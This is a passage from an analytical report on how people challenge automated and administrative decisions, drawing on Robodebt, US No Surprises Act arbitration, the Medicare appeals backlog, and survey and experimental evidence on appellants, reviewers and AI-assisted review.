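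The first is a lack of transparency, which about 90% of the selected passages mentioned. When campaigners challenged a police force's use of facial recognition in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, an expert without access to the datasets could not comment on whether the software discriminated. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked the Home Office for the criteria in a tool that helps to identify sham marriages and received only part of what it requested. Faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, led to false accusations against people running branches, and in the litigation over the system the Post Office disclosed important records of known errors very late.

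The second obstacle is that existing law often does not settle who is responsible for an automated error or what remedy the affected person can have. Claimants also face high legal costs and normally have no more than three months to apply for judicial review, which is little time to find out how a system works. The third is a lack of technical expertise. In a dispute involving the exams regulator Ofqual, a tribunal's limited technical knowledge made it harder to judge the significance of statistical data. Philip Sales, a Supreme Court judge, has warned about technical illiteracy in the courts. Parties can hire experts, but that adds cost and delay, and a judge may still struggle with the evidence.

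The study is more useful as a list of possible obstacles than as a measure of how common they are. Alshehri selected only documents that mention problems with reviewing automated decisions, so cases that went smoothly were unlikely to be included. The 90% is a share of the selected passages, not of actual reviews. One researcher chose and labelled the texts, and some came from criminal or commercial law because there were too few on government decisions. Most of the texts concerned courts, and Alshehri found no case that an ombudsman had investigated, so the study offers little direct evidence about ombudsman review. Alshehri's doctoral thesis, *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (2025), identifies the same three obstacles by the same method, so it does not confirm them independently.

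Some of her examples also have little to do with technology. In *Johnson*, four women challenged the way Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, counted their wages when two paydays fell in one monthly assessment period. The judges mainly had to decide what the regulations meant, a question that would have arisen even if a clerk had done the calculation by hand.

### What reviewers need to know about a system

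Alshehri reports that the experts in her documents regarded all such systems as "black boxes" whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, but this description does not fit the two Australian systems well. Reviewers did not need to read source code in either case. Robodebt's central error was a division by 26, which a tribunal member could check by hand, and the compliance framework cancelled a payment whenever an officer recorded a failure without an excuse.

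The reviewers lacked information from outside the individual file. A tribunal member with one Robodebt case could see that an average was poor evidence, but could not tell how many other debts rested on it or that government lawyers had doubted the method from the start. In the compliance framework, an officer's note that a person had no reasonable excuse looked the same whether or not the officer had gone on to consider whether to cancel. A reviewer would have needed to know that the software left no room for that second step. The Dutch risk model comes closest to the black box of Alshehri's documents, but even there the simplest evidence of bias would have come from comparing scores by nationality.

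An ombudsman who can start an investigation without a complaint is better placed than a tribunal to collect such evidence, because a tribunal must wait for an appeal and then decide that appeal. The Australian and Finnish ombudsmen have this power. One of the organisations in Alshehri's sample points out that Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman does not, so it could not have opened an inquiry like the one into the compliance framework without a complaint. The 2017 Robodebt report shows the risk of relying on this power alone. The same Australian office investigated both schemes, but in 2017 the departments defended Robodebt and managed what the investigators saw, whereas in 2024 DEWR reported its own error and had already obtained advice that the cancellations were probably unlawful.

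Australia's disclosure rules are becoming stricter, but they will not give reviewers everything they need. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people, but they will not have to explain how the programs work. Federal agencies must separately publish statements about their use of AI, but a February 2026 evaluation cited by Carney found patchy compliance. If the details of a future scheme appear only in cabinet papers, claimants will not be able to get them through a freedom of information request. The Royal Commission recommended ending the automatic exemption for cabinet documents, but the government refused.

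## What happened when dispute numbers rose sharply

Australia's tribunal received about 400 Robodebt cases, too few for its members to see the size of the problem. By contrast, two American review systems received far more disputes than they could decide on time. One settles what insurers pay certain doctors and hospitals, and the other hears appeals over Medicare payments. Medical businesses brought nearly all the disputes in the first and caused the surge in the second. Both systems are therefore good tests of capacity and of how fees and rewards affect filing, but they do not measure whether an individual like Peter Lund can get a review.

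### Choosing between two offers

The No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, stops most large bills to privately insured patients who receive emergency care outside their insurer's network, or who are treated by an out-of-network doctor at an in-network hospital. The patient pays the usual in-network share. The doctor and the insurer have 30 business days to agree on the rest, after which either can take the dispute to a private arbitrator certified by the government.

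Suppose an emergency doctor treats such a patient, and the insurer's median in-network rate for the service is $200. The insurer offers $200 and the doctor asks for $630. As the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025) explains, the arbitrator weighs the median rate against factors such as the doctor's training and experience, and must pick one of the two offers, so an award of $400 is impossible. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee, which in 2026 is $425 to $800 for a single dispute. Each side also pays the government a fee, which was $115 until June 2026.

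Congress expected this design to produce compromise, because an extreme offer should lose. But if doctors win 85% of the time and the arbitrator charges $500, the doctor in the example can expect to gain:

0.85 × $430 − 0.15 × $500 − $115 = $175.50

Filing pays as long as the paperwork costs less than the expected gain. Asking for less would help the doctor only if it raised the chance of winning, which is already high. In 2025 the median award to winning providers was 445% of the median in-network rate. *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs* (Hoadley and Watts, 2026) found no evidence of a ceiling on the amounts arbitrators will accept.

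### From 22,000 expected disputes to 2.6 million

Federal agencies originally expected 17,333 disputes a year, plus 4,899 from air ambulance companies, according to *The Substantial Costs Of The No Surprises Act Arbitration Process* (Hoadley and Watts, 2025). Providers and insurers filed about 200,000 in the last eight and a half months of 2022, 679,000 in 2023, 1.46 million in 2024, nearly 2.6 million in 2025 and 1.75 million in the first half of 2026.

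Providers file more than 99% of the disputes. Three organisations accounted for over three-quarters of the individual charges that arbitrators ruled on in 2025: Radiology Partners, a national group of radiologists; TeamHealth, which staffs emergency departments; and HaloMD, which files disputes on behalf of other providers. These organisations can spread the work of learning the system over hundreds of thousands of claims.

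The arbitrators fell behind at once. They reached a decision in only 8% of the disputes filed in the first year, according to the Departments of Health and Human Services, Labor, and the Treasury's *Clearing the Independent Dispute Resolution Backlog* (2025), and more than 600,000 disputes were waiting at the start of 2025. Then the queue shrank while filings kept rising. The half-yearly figures come from two editions of CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*:

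| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes filed | 853,374 | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Disputes closed | 911,088 | 1,349,343 | 1,449,900 |
| Rulings on payment | 698,968 | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Rulings within 30 business days | 29% | 37% | 62% |
| Providers' win rate | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Default decisions | 22% | 22% | 17% |
| Disputes that arbitrators found ineligible | 20% | 17% | 19% |

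By late 2025 the arbitrators were issuing about 9,000 rulings every working day. The published figures show that the arbitrators became faster, but not how carefully they read each file.

### Why providers win so often

Providers won 88% of arbitrated disputes in early 2025, but they chose which claims to take to arbitration, so this is not the rate at which insurers underpaid. In an insurers' survey, providers accepted the first payment on about 76% of their claims under the Act and settled 18% through negotiation, so only about 6% reached an arbitrator.

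Default decisions explain little of providers' win rate, unlike at Europe's social media dispute bodies. Here a side loses by default if it fails to submit an offer or pay its fees. CMS reports that in early 2025 providers won 91% of default decisions and 87% of the others.

The choice of arbitrator may matter more. Hoadley and Watts analysed data for the last quarter of 2025, the first to include arbitrators' names. They found that providers won 99.4% of disputes before Island Peer Review Organization, with a median award of 601% of the in-network rate, and 54.5% before Medical Evaluators of Texas, with a median award of 159%. Providers get the first say in choosing an arbitrator, and the firms with the highest win rates and awards also received the most cases. Michael Geist found the same pattern in domain name disputes, where trademark owners chose the forum.

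Some arbitrators attribute high awards to defaults and incomplete submissions by insurers, and arbitration firms may also receive different kinds of claims. CMS assigns an arbitrator at random when the two sides cannot agree on one, so researchers could test the second explanation by comparing only those disputes. If the gap between firms persisted, the mix of cases could not explain it.

Results from state systems give some reason to think that the federal rules affect outcomes. *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers won 45% of the 252 cases in Virginia's arbitration system in the year to May 2025, 60% in Washington and 66% in New Jersey. But in New York they won 81%, close to the federal rate. The state systems also hear different disputes, so the comparison is at most weak evidence.

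Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Act, wrote to six arbitrators to ask how they decide awards and how they are paid, according to *Top Democrat investigates No Surprises arbiters* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). In October he introduced a bill to abolish the arbitration process, according to *New bill would overhaul the No Surprises Act's arbitration process* (Halleman, 2026). That month, groups representing insurers and employers asked CMS to stop approving arbitrators until it sets stricter standards, according to *Insurers, employers urge CMS to pause No Surprises arbiter recertifications* (Hughes, 2026).

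### Disputes that did not belong in the system

Before ruling on payment, an arbitrator must check that the federal process covers the dispute. State law may apply instead, the provider may have a contract with the insurer, or the parties may still be in the 90-day cooling-off period that follows a ruling on the same service. CMS calls these checks the main cause of delay.

Arbitrators rejected 17% to 19% of filings as ineligible in 2025. *No Surprises Act IDR Disputes* (DeFreitas, 2025) describes a survey by two insurer trade associations in which insurers put the share at about 39%, and at 45% for non-emergency care. Applied to 2025 filings, the difference between the arbitrators' and insurers' figures is more than 500,000 disputes.

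Both counts come from interested parties. Insurers formally challenged 42% of disputes in late 2025, so their 39% may largely reflect those objections. Arbitrators earn nothing from a dispute they reject, and checking one properly takes time.

Insurers have sued over disputes they say were ineligible. SCP Health, another staffing company, filed 954 disputes against Anthem's Virginia subsidiary on a single day. The subsidiary alleges that 943 were ineligible and says it still lost 329 of those. Judges in California, Texas and Georgia have dismissed similar suits because the Act makes awards final, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*. The Georgia judge thought it more plausible that the insurer was making "lowball offers" than that providers and arbitrators had conspired against it. Appeals are under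 way. The litigation has not yet produced an outside count of ineligible disputes, which a random sample of files could supply fairly cheaply.

### The $22.4 billion estimate

Hoadley and Watts estimate that arbitration cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025, of which $16.6 billion fell in 2025. The largest part, $15.6 billion, is the amount by which awards exceeded insurers' median in-network rates. Another $4.2 billion is the parties' own administrative costs, and $2.7 billion is fees.

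The $15.6 billion went to doctors, hospitals and their investors, so it cost insurers and their customers money but was not spent on deciding disputes. Providers also argue that the median rate understates the market price. Even if the fair price were twice the median, the 2025 estimate would fall by only about $2.3 billion.

The other two parts, which cover the cost of the review itself, total $6.9 billion for about 4.9 million disputes, or roughly $1,400 each. Most of that is based on the agencies' forecast that each dispute would cost the two sides $857 in staff time, which may be far too high for a company that files thousands of nearly identical claims. Even so, most rulings in late 2025 concerned services with a median rate of $100 to $500, and arbitrating many of them probably cost more than the in-network price of the care.

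### The Medicare hearings backlog

A hospital that loses the first two stages of a Medicare appeal can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who by law has 90 days to decide. In 2015 more than 886,000 appeals were pending, according to the American Hospital Association's summary of the official figures (AHA, 2019). By 2018 hospitals were waiting more than three years (RACmonitor, *Court Orders HHS to Clear Medicare Appeals Backlog By 2022*).

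The association blamed recovery auditors, private contractors that look for improper past payments and keep a share of what they recover. Such an auditor gains from refusing doubtful claims, while the judges have to handle the appeals. Porter, a journalist at HealthLeaders, quotes the association's lawyer as saying that the backlog developed "only after the contractors began their work". The association was suing the government at the time, but the figures partly support its claim. Appeals against the auditors' decisions fell from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018, and the backlog shrank over the same period.

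Each judge's team had already sped up, from about 500 appeals decided in 2009 to about 1,000 in 2014. Their office, the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, warned in its 2019 budget request that going beyond this would leave too little time for reasoned decisions, though it had a motive to say so because it was asking for money. At 1,000 appeals a year, one team would have needed 886 years to clear the 2015 queue.

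The hospitals had sued in 2014. The queue had reached 426,594 appeals by November 2018, when a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the health department to cut it by 19% within the first fiscal year, 49% within two and 75% within three, and to clear it by the end of fiscal 2022. The department beat the early targets. By September 2021 the queue was down to 60,062, more than 85% below the starting point, according to AHA. The court later set a final target of a 98% cut by March 2023, and the department told the judge that it had surpassed this target, with 663 appeals left (HHS 2023).

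The queue had already more than halved between 2015 and 2018, before the order. The order's main effect was probably to hold the department to a timetable for clearing the rest.

### What reduced the queues

Congress raised funding for Medicare's hearings office by 70% so that it could hire more judges. The office planned to hire 80, enough for about 80,000 more decisions a year at the existing pace. It also opened regional offices and let staff lawyers decide cases that did not need a hearing, according to HFMA (2021). In No Surprises Act arbitration, rulings rose by 55% between late 2024 and early 2025, before two new arbitrators began taking cases in September 2025. The existing firms expanded because each extra eligible dispute brought them a fee. Paying by the case therefore added capacity faster than a public budget did, but it also gave the arbitrators a reason to welcome more disputes.

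In mid-2019, AHA (2019) attributed most of Medicare's progress to more decisions and to settlement conferences, in which a hospital and the government negotiate over many claims at once. Medicare also used statistical sampling, one of several measures JD Supra lists. A judge decides a random sample of a hospital's claims and applies the result to the rest, so a hospital with 5,000 similar claims might need only a few hundred rulings. Settlement conferences and sampling both depend on one party having many cases, so they would not help Lund, who has one.

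The No Surprises Act has a negotiation stage, but CMS received reports that parties were not taking it seriously, for example by sending notices that listed vast numbers of services. In Texas's state system, by contrast, the parties settled about two-thirds of more than 500,000 cases before arbitration.

Batching lets a provider combine similar charges in one dispute, and batches made up 31% of rulings in 2025. One earlier batch contained 453 charges. Since 1 November 2026, batches have been limited to 50 charges under a rule that CMS summarises in *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026). Batching saves arbitrators from opening a new file for each charge, but it also makes small claims cheaper to bring. The highest fee in 2026 for a batch of up to 25 charges is $1,125, or $45 a charge for a full batch.

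Checks at the point of filing were probably the cheapest improvement. The government's website now blocks duplicate disputes and those filed during the cooling-off period, and the share of disputes that arbitrators reject fell from 69% in early 2022 to 19% in late 2025. Filers also learned the rules in that time, so the checks did not cause the whole drop. The 2026 rule will go further by giving arbitrators five business days to decide whether a dispute is eligible, requiring insurers to join a registry, and requiring the parties to open negotiations through the website.

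The same rule cut the government's filing fee from $115 to $15, although the agencies had first proposed $150 for most disputes and $75 for small ones, according to HFMA's *Dispute resolution likely to be more disruptive*. In the earlier example, the lower fee raises the doctor's expected gain from $175.50 to $275.50 and, ignoring paperwork, reduces the smallest amount worth disputing from about $224 to $106. *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (2026), from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, reports that the agencies expect the lower fee to raise filings by about 30% and the other changes to cut ineligible filings by at least half. If both forecasts are right and ineligible filings halve, total filings will still be about 18% higher using the arbitrators' count of ineligible disputes, or 5% higher using the insurers'.

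The timing may make matters worse at first, because the lower fee has applied since 11 June (CMS, *Notices*, 2026) but the new website's negotiation feature is not due until 2027. In *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026), insurers said that incentives in the process needed fixing. The Schaeffer analysis suggests that Congress could allow higher fees, since current law ties them to the government's running costs.

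A higher fee would be a reasonable way to restrain Radiology Partners but a poor way to restrain individuals. The Financial Ombudsman Service compromised when it began charging professional representatives but kept complaints free for everyone else.

Medicare's queue shrank permanently, partly because fewer appeals came in. In the last quarter of fiscal 2021, the judges received only 7,930 new ones. The arbitrators have caught up even though the number of disputes filed with them is still growing by about half each year.

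### AI on both sides

Companies such as HaloMD already file disputes in very large numbers, and generative AI offers individuals some of the same help. Fight Health Insurance, a free service that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, takes a denial letter and drafts an appeal for the patient to check and send. It could have written Lund's appeal in minutes, but he won because of his physiotherapist's notes, which it could not have supplied.

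Patients with HealthCare.gov plans appealed about three in every thousand denied claims in 2024. If AI tools raised that to three in a hundred, insurers would receive about 2.6 million appeals a year, matching the number of No Surprises Act disputes filed in 2025. If the same share of appeals went on to external review, outside reviewers would receive about 57,000 cases instead of 5,881. That share could easily rise too, because software can write a request for external review as quickly as it writes the first appeal.

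In 2025 Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers, rejected a claim that Branden Deysel had prepared with ChatGPT and criticised the reliance on the chatbot. Deysel had filed the claim more than two years after leaving the job, although the time limit was 21 days. A single case cannot show how common such filings are, but it does show how they take up a tribunal's time, because a person had to read the claim to find that it was hopeless. An automatic check of the dates, like the one on the No Surprises Act website, would have caught the late filing immediately.

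Review bodies use AI as well. The US Social Security Administration's Insight software scans draft rulings on disability benefits for possible errors, such as a missing explanation, and staff make the decision. In September 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute, and stressed that the decision was his own. That November the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it is issued.

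Staff can easily verify a tool's warning about a missed deadline or missing explanation, but a summary is harder to check without reading the documents it was meant to replace. If a summary of Lund's file left out the physiotherapist's notes, a careful doctor could uphold the denial without knowing the notes existed.

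## Surveys and experiments on appellants and reviewers

Software that drafts appeals can help only people who know they may appeal. KFF (2023) asked 3,605 insured American adults whether they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an outside medical expert if their insurer refused care they thought they needed. Of these, 40% said yes, 9% said no and 51% were unsure. In KFF's later breakdown, awareness was 58% among people with Medicare but 34% among people with marketplace plans, who must request outside review themselves.

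### Who appeals and who gives up

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2026) reports a survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, conducted between July and October 2025. Of these adults, 21% said that in the previous year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of them appealed.

Insurers' own counts show a much lower appeal rate. Patients on HealthCare.gov appealed about three in every thousand denied claims. Insurers count every refused claim, including duplicates that a patient may never notice, while people answering a survey remember the refusals that left them with a bill or without care. Some respondents may also count a phone call as an appeal. In KFF's survey, 53% of people who had a problem with their insurance contacted the insurer, but only 10% filed a formal appeal,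 though some of the problems, such as a doctor having no free appointments, could not be appealed. A phone call may get a bill corrected, but it does not usually complete the internal appeal that a patient needs before going to an outside reviewer.

Many people who did not appeal a denial told the Commonwealth Fund that they thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact. An earlier survey by the foundation found similar reasons for not challenging unexpected bills. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports that 54% of people who left such a bill unchallenged were unsure of their right to challenge it. The other reasons were lack of time, a sum too small to bother with and not knowing whom to contact, each given by 25% to 29%.

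The pessimism about results was only partly justified. Of the people who challenged a refusal to authorise care, 30% got the care, about a quarter got approval for something different, and a third lost. A third of those who challenged a refusal to pay had their bill reduced or cancelled. The people who gave up might have done worse, because their cases were probably weaker on average. Nearly 80% of people with a decision on a prior authorisation appeal had waited at least two weeks for it. In one of the foundation's focus groups, Oscar said he had paid for his lab tests, partly because he feared for his credit record. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) describes a newer patient survey in which most people who met a delay or denial abandoned the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won.

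The Commonwealth Fund's "about half" is less precise than the size of its survey suggests, because it is based on roughly 960 people, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The response rate was also low, at 14.4% for people contacted by post and under 3% for the others. Weighting corrects for characteristics such as age, but people willing to complete a long survey may also be more willing to complete an appeal, in which case the true share is lower.

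**Income and education.** In the earlier survey, people with low to moderate incomes, people under 50 and Hispanic adults were the most likely to be unsure whether they had the right to challenge a bill (Medical Xpress, 2024). In KFF's survey, 58% of college graduates found some aspect of their cover difficult to understand, compared with 51% of all insured adults.

Among people with employer plans, 49% of those with three or more chronic conditions reported that their insurer had delayed or denied care, compared with 16% of those with none (KFF data reproduced in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Those with chronic disease on employer-sponsored health plans report frequent denials*). These figures do not measure how often people appeal. If poorer patients appeal less because they are less sure of their rights, appeal records will under-represent them. Confirming this would require comparing appeal rates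 across income groups among people with similar denials.

Social media users meet similar obstacles. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's older survey of 519 users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble finding out how to start, or never received an answer.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what people want before they contest a decision. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that a risk model had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. Amsterdam had designed such a model but had not put it into use. The interviewees wanted to talk to the officials who ran the system to understand the result. They also wanted help from outsiders such as legal advisers, and from other people whom the model had flagged.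 An appeal form would have provided little of this. Contact with other flagged people could also reveal a fault that each person would miss alone, as the Robodebt cases showed.

### How people judge review procedures

Most experiments on review procedures use vignettes, short invented cases that participants rate or choose between. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 American job seekers online. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they preferred to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and whether it offered various safeguards. Because each feature varied independently, they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that participants would pick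 a system.

| Change to the system | Change in the chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
| Applicant can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
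| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Applicants therefore valued an appeal a little over half as much as a large cut in errors, and more than twice as much as an audit. Appeals may not correct more mistakes than audits, since an audit could find a fault affecting thousands of applicants, but an audit gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the decision.

The experiment mainly tested why people value an appeal. If they want it to correct mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. Suppose a system assesses 100 qualified applicants and appeals reverse half of its wrongful rejections. Appeals would then help five people at a 10% error rate and fifteen at 30%. Yet participants valued an appeal about the same at both error rates. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than five percentage points as negligible,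 and the change for appeals would have counted as negligible even with a limit of three.

People may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, regardless of what it corrects. The researchers point out two other possible explanations. Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a company whose system made so many mistakes, or they may have assumed that a company offering appeals made fewer mistakes than the stated rate. The description left out how well the appeal worked, how long it took and whether the second human worked for the employer. The result therefore supports offering some kind of appeal but does not show that applicants would prefer an outside reviewer.

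In an earlier experiment on loans by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), summarised by Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who the reviewer was. In another, by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), adding a human supervisor to an automated lender did not make the decision seem fairer. This result differed from that of the hiring experiment, perhaps because the humans there made the decision, whereas the supervisor only oversaw the system.

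People also tend to prefer a human reviewer to an automated one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggested that this is because people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives, which fits that explanation. If this is right, complainants prefer human reviewers partly because they hope to persuade them, but a reviewer who is easy to persuade is not necessarily accurate.

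### Independence and agreement with the outcome

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users four real posts each, chosen because people disagreed about them. For each post, participants read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had decided to remove it or leave it up. They then answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, and the researchers combined the answers into a score with a range of 20 points.

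Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. The differences between contractors and the other three were too small to distinguish from chance. Whether participants agreed with the decision made a far larger difference, of up to 7.4 points.

The researchers had expected independence from Facebook to count in favour of panels and juries, but participants rarely mentioned it when explaining their choices. Of the 25 or so people who thought the expert panel the most impartial, only two gave independence as a reason, while more mentioned training or the benefit of having several people decide. These numbers are very small, as the study had only 93 participants, and the participants were not judging decisions about their own posts. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that complainants will notice or reward independence, which is a problem when they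 choose the review body, as users do under Article 21.

The experiment also illustrates why vignettes cannot measure accuracy. The researchers assigned each outcome at random, so the expert panel's decisions were no better than the algorithm's, yet participants gave the panel a higher score. A review body could likewise improve its reputation by listing experts among its members, even if its decisions did not improve.

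### Whether reviewers agree with one another

Peter Lund won because one doctor found his physiotherapist's notes convincing. Another doctor might have read the same file and upheld the denial. To measure how consistent reviewers are, a researcher would give the same files to two reviewers who could not confer and count how often they agreed.

The result needs a baseline, because reviewers agree on some files by chance. New York's reviewers overturn about 47% of denials. Two reviewers who overturned 47% at random, without opening the files, would still agree half the time:

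0.47 × 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.50

Agreement on 75% of files would therefore give a kappa statistic of only 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement.

Older research on other kinds of decision raises the concern that outcomes depend on who decides. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how American immigration judges in the same court decided asylum claims from the same country. In Miami, Colombian applicants had an 88% chance of winning before one judge and a 5% chance before another. The judges heard different cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

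Scientific peer review is a closer match to the two-reviewer test. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Doctors reviewing denials may be more consistent because they can consult clinical guidelines, while conference committees must choose between papers of similar quality to fill a limited number of places. But an IRO often uses a single reviewer, so nobody else can catch an unusual judgment.

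Inconsistent reviewers also make weak appeals worthwhile. If reviewers overturn 30% of correct denials, an organisation that files thousands of weak cases will win about 30% of them. A patient with one strong case may still lose by chance.

### Whether an algorithm's output sways the reviewer

The outside doctor may see the software's estimate of 0.31 in Lund's file. The doctor does not have to defer to the plan, but the estimate can influence even a doctor who intends to ignore it.

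Experiments on people who advise or decide with the help of algorithms give mixed results. Sele and Chugunova (2024) let participants adjust an algorithm's predictions and found that participants were less likely to correct the least accurate predictions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had recently made them wary.

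Newer evidence from real loans suggests that human reviewers can add information that software misses. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American lending company that randomly selected some borrowers for checks by staff after software had assessed them. Staff charged these borrowers higher interest rates than others with identical recorded credit profiles. The increases helped to predict who would default, even after accounting for the software's predictions, so the staff were not merely copying the software or raising rates arbitrarily. However, the staff worked for the lender and reviewed borrowers who had not complained. Their checks corrected mistakes that would have cost the lender money, while an appeal is meant to correct mistakes that harm the applicant.

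Reviewers may also use AI themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference ICML randomly assigned peer reviewers in 2026 to a strict or a permissive policy on language models. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using them, compared with 22.5% under the strict one. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were almost identical. This suggests that the policy had little effect on overall leniency, but individual decisions could still have changed, since swapping one accepted paper for another leaves the rate unchanged. The reviewers also mostly used the models to polish their writing and understand the papers, which is different from reading an insurer's estimate that a patient did not need care.

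California could test consistency and deference together, because two companies now review its health plan disputes. The state could send 600 files to both for about $840,000 at 2026 prices. For half of the files, neither reviewer would see the output of the insurer's software, and their disagreements would measure consistency. For the other half, one reviewer chosen at random would see it. If those reviewers upheld more denials than their counterparts, the output would probably be swaying them. The test would detect a difference of roughly six percentage points or more, but it would work only for files in which the insurer had disclosed that output.

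## Arguments about whether case-by-case review can scale

California's two review companies see only about 5,000 disputes a year. *Deny and Delay?*, by KFF Health News, reports that the state does not collect the total number of denials, so the share that reaches review is unknown. Defenders of individual review say it corrects errors, treats people with respect, deters careless decisions and exposes faults that affect many others. Critics doubt that rulings on so few cases can do much of this.

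American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Kaminski and Urban argue in detail that the United States should add a right for individuals to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They would model this right on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

"The Right to Contest AI" compares four existing procedures, which differ in how precise their rules are and in whether they give people a substantive right as well as a procedure. The Fair Credit Billing Act is among the most precise. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must resolve the dispute within 90 days, and the cardholder need not pay the disputed sum until then. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but no set procedure,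 so each organisation has to work out what the right requires. Fixed steps make it much easier to handle millions of disputes.

Under all four procedures, people complain first to the organisation that holds the data or made the decision. Kaminski and Urban's argument therefore supports a right to object more directly than a right to an outside reviewer. The case for outside review also depends on showing that organisations judge their own decisions too leniently. External overturn rates near 50% support that claim for appealed cases, but not for denials in general.

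### Correcting errors

Peter Lund's objection improved the decision because he could supply his physiotherapist's notes. Checking the plan's own file again would not have produced them.

In 1973 and 1974, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that appeals were a poor way to control the quality of decisions on American welfare and disability claims. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) describes his reasoning. Hearings depend on claimants being "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful" at presenting facts, and most claimants were not. In a 1965 study, only two of several hundred people who had been refused aid knew enough about hearings to use them. Mashaw wanted agencies, rather than claimants, to be responsible for finding errors. Agencies would set standards for accuracy and speed, check decisions continually, and respond to recurring mistakes with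 training or more staff.

One reply is to ask less of the claimant. Henry Friendly, a federal judge, suggested in 1975 that in mass programmes the decision-maker should collect the facts instead of waiting for the parties to present them. Ombudsmen already work this way. An IRO doctor who had to ask hospitals for missing records could have found the physiotherapist's notes even if Lund had not known they mattered. Lund would still have had to request the review, but Medicare Advantage removes that step by automatically forwarding upheld denials for review.

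Mashaw's alternative has been seriously tested at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits. The board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft decisions, and a team of lawyers checked them and wrote to the judge about any legal error before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, the unchecked decisions are a fair comparison group. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the board.

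The board also used the checks to calculate an "accuracy" score, so every error the lawyers recorded made the board look worse. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the board used the programme to reassure Congress. Ho and Marcus (2019) report in *When the VA Misrepresents Performance, Veterans Suffer* that the board issued 62% more decisions in 2018 than the year before and reported 94% accuracy. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, later found that the board still checked a random sample each month but had not fully assessed the causes of common errors.

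This was one programme at one agency, and quality checks might work better where there is no score to keep high. The researchers could tell that the programme had failed only because they could compare its results with reversals by an outside court to which veterans could appeal. Ames and colleagues recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management.

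### Respect for the person

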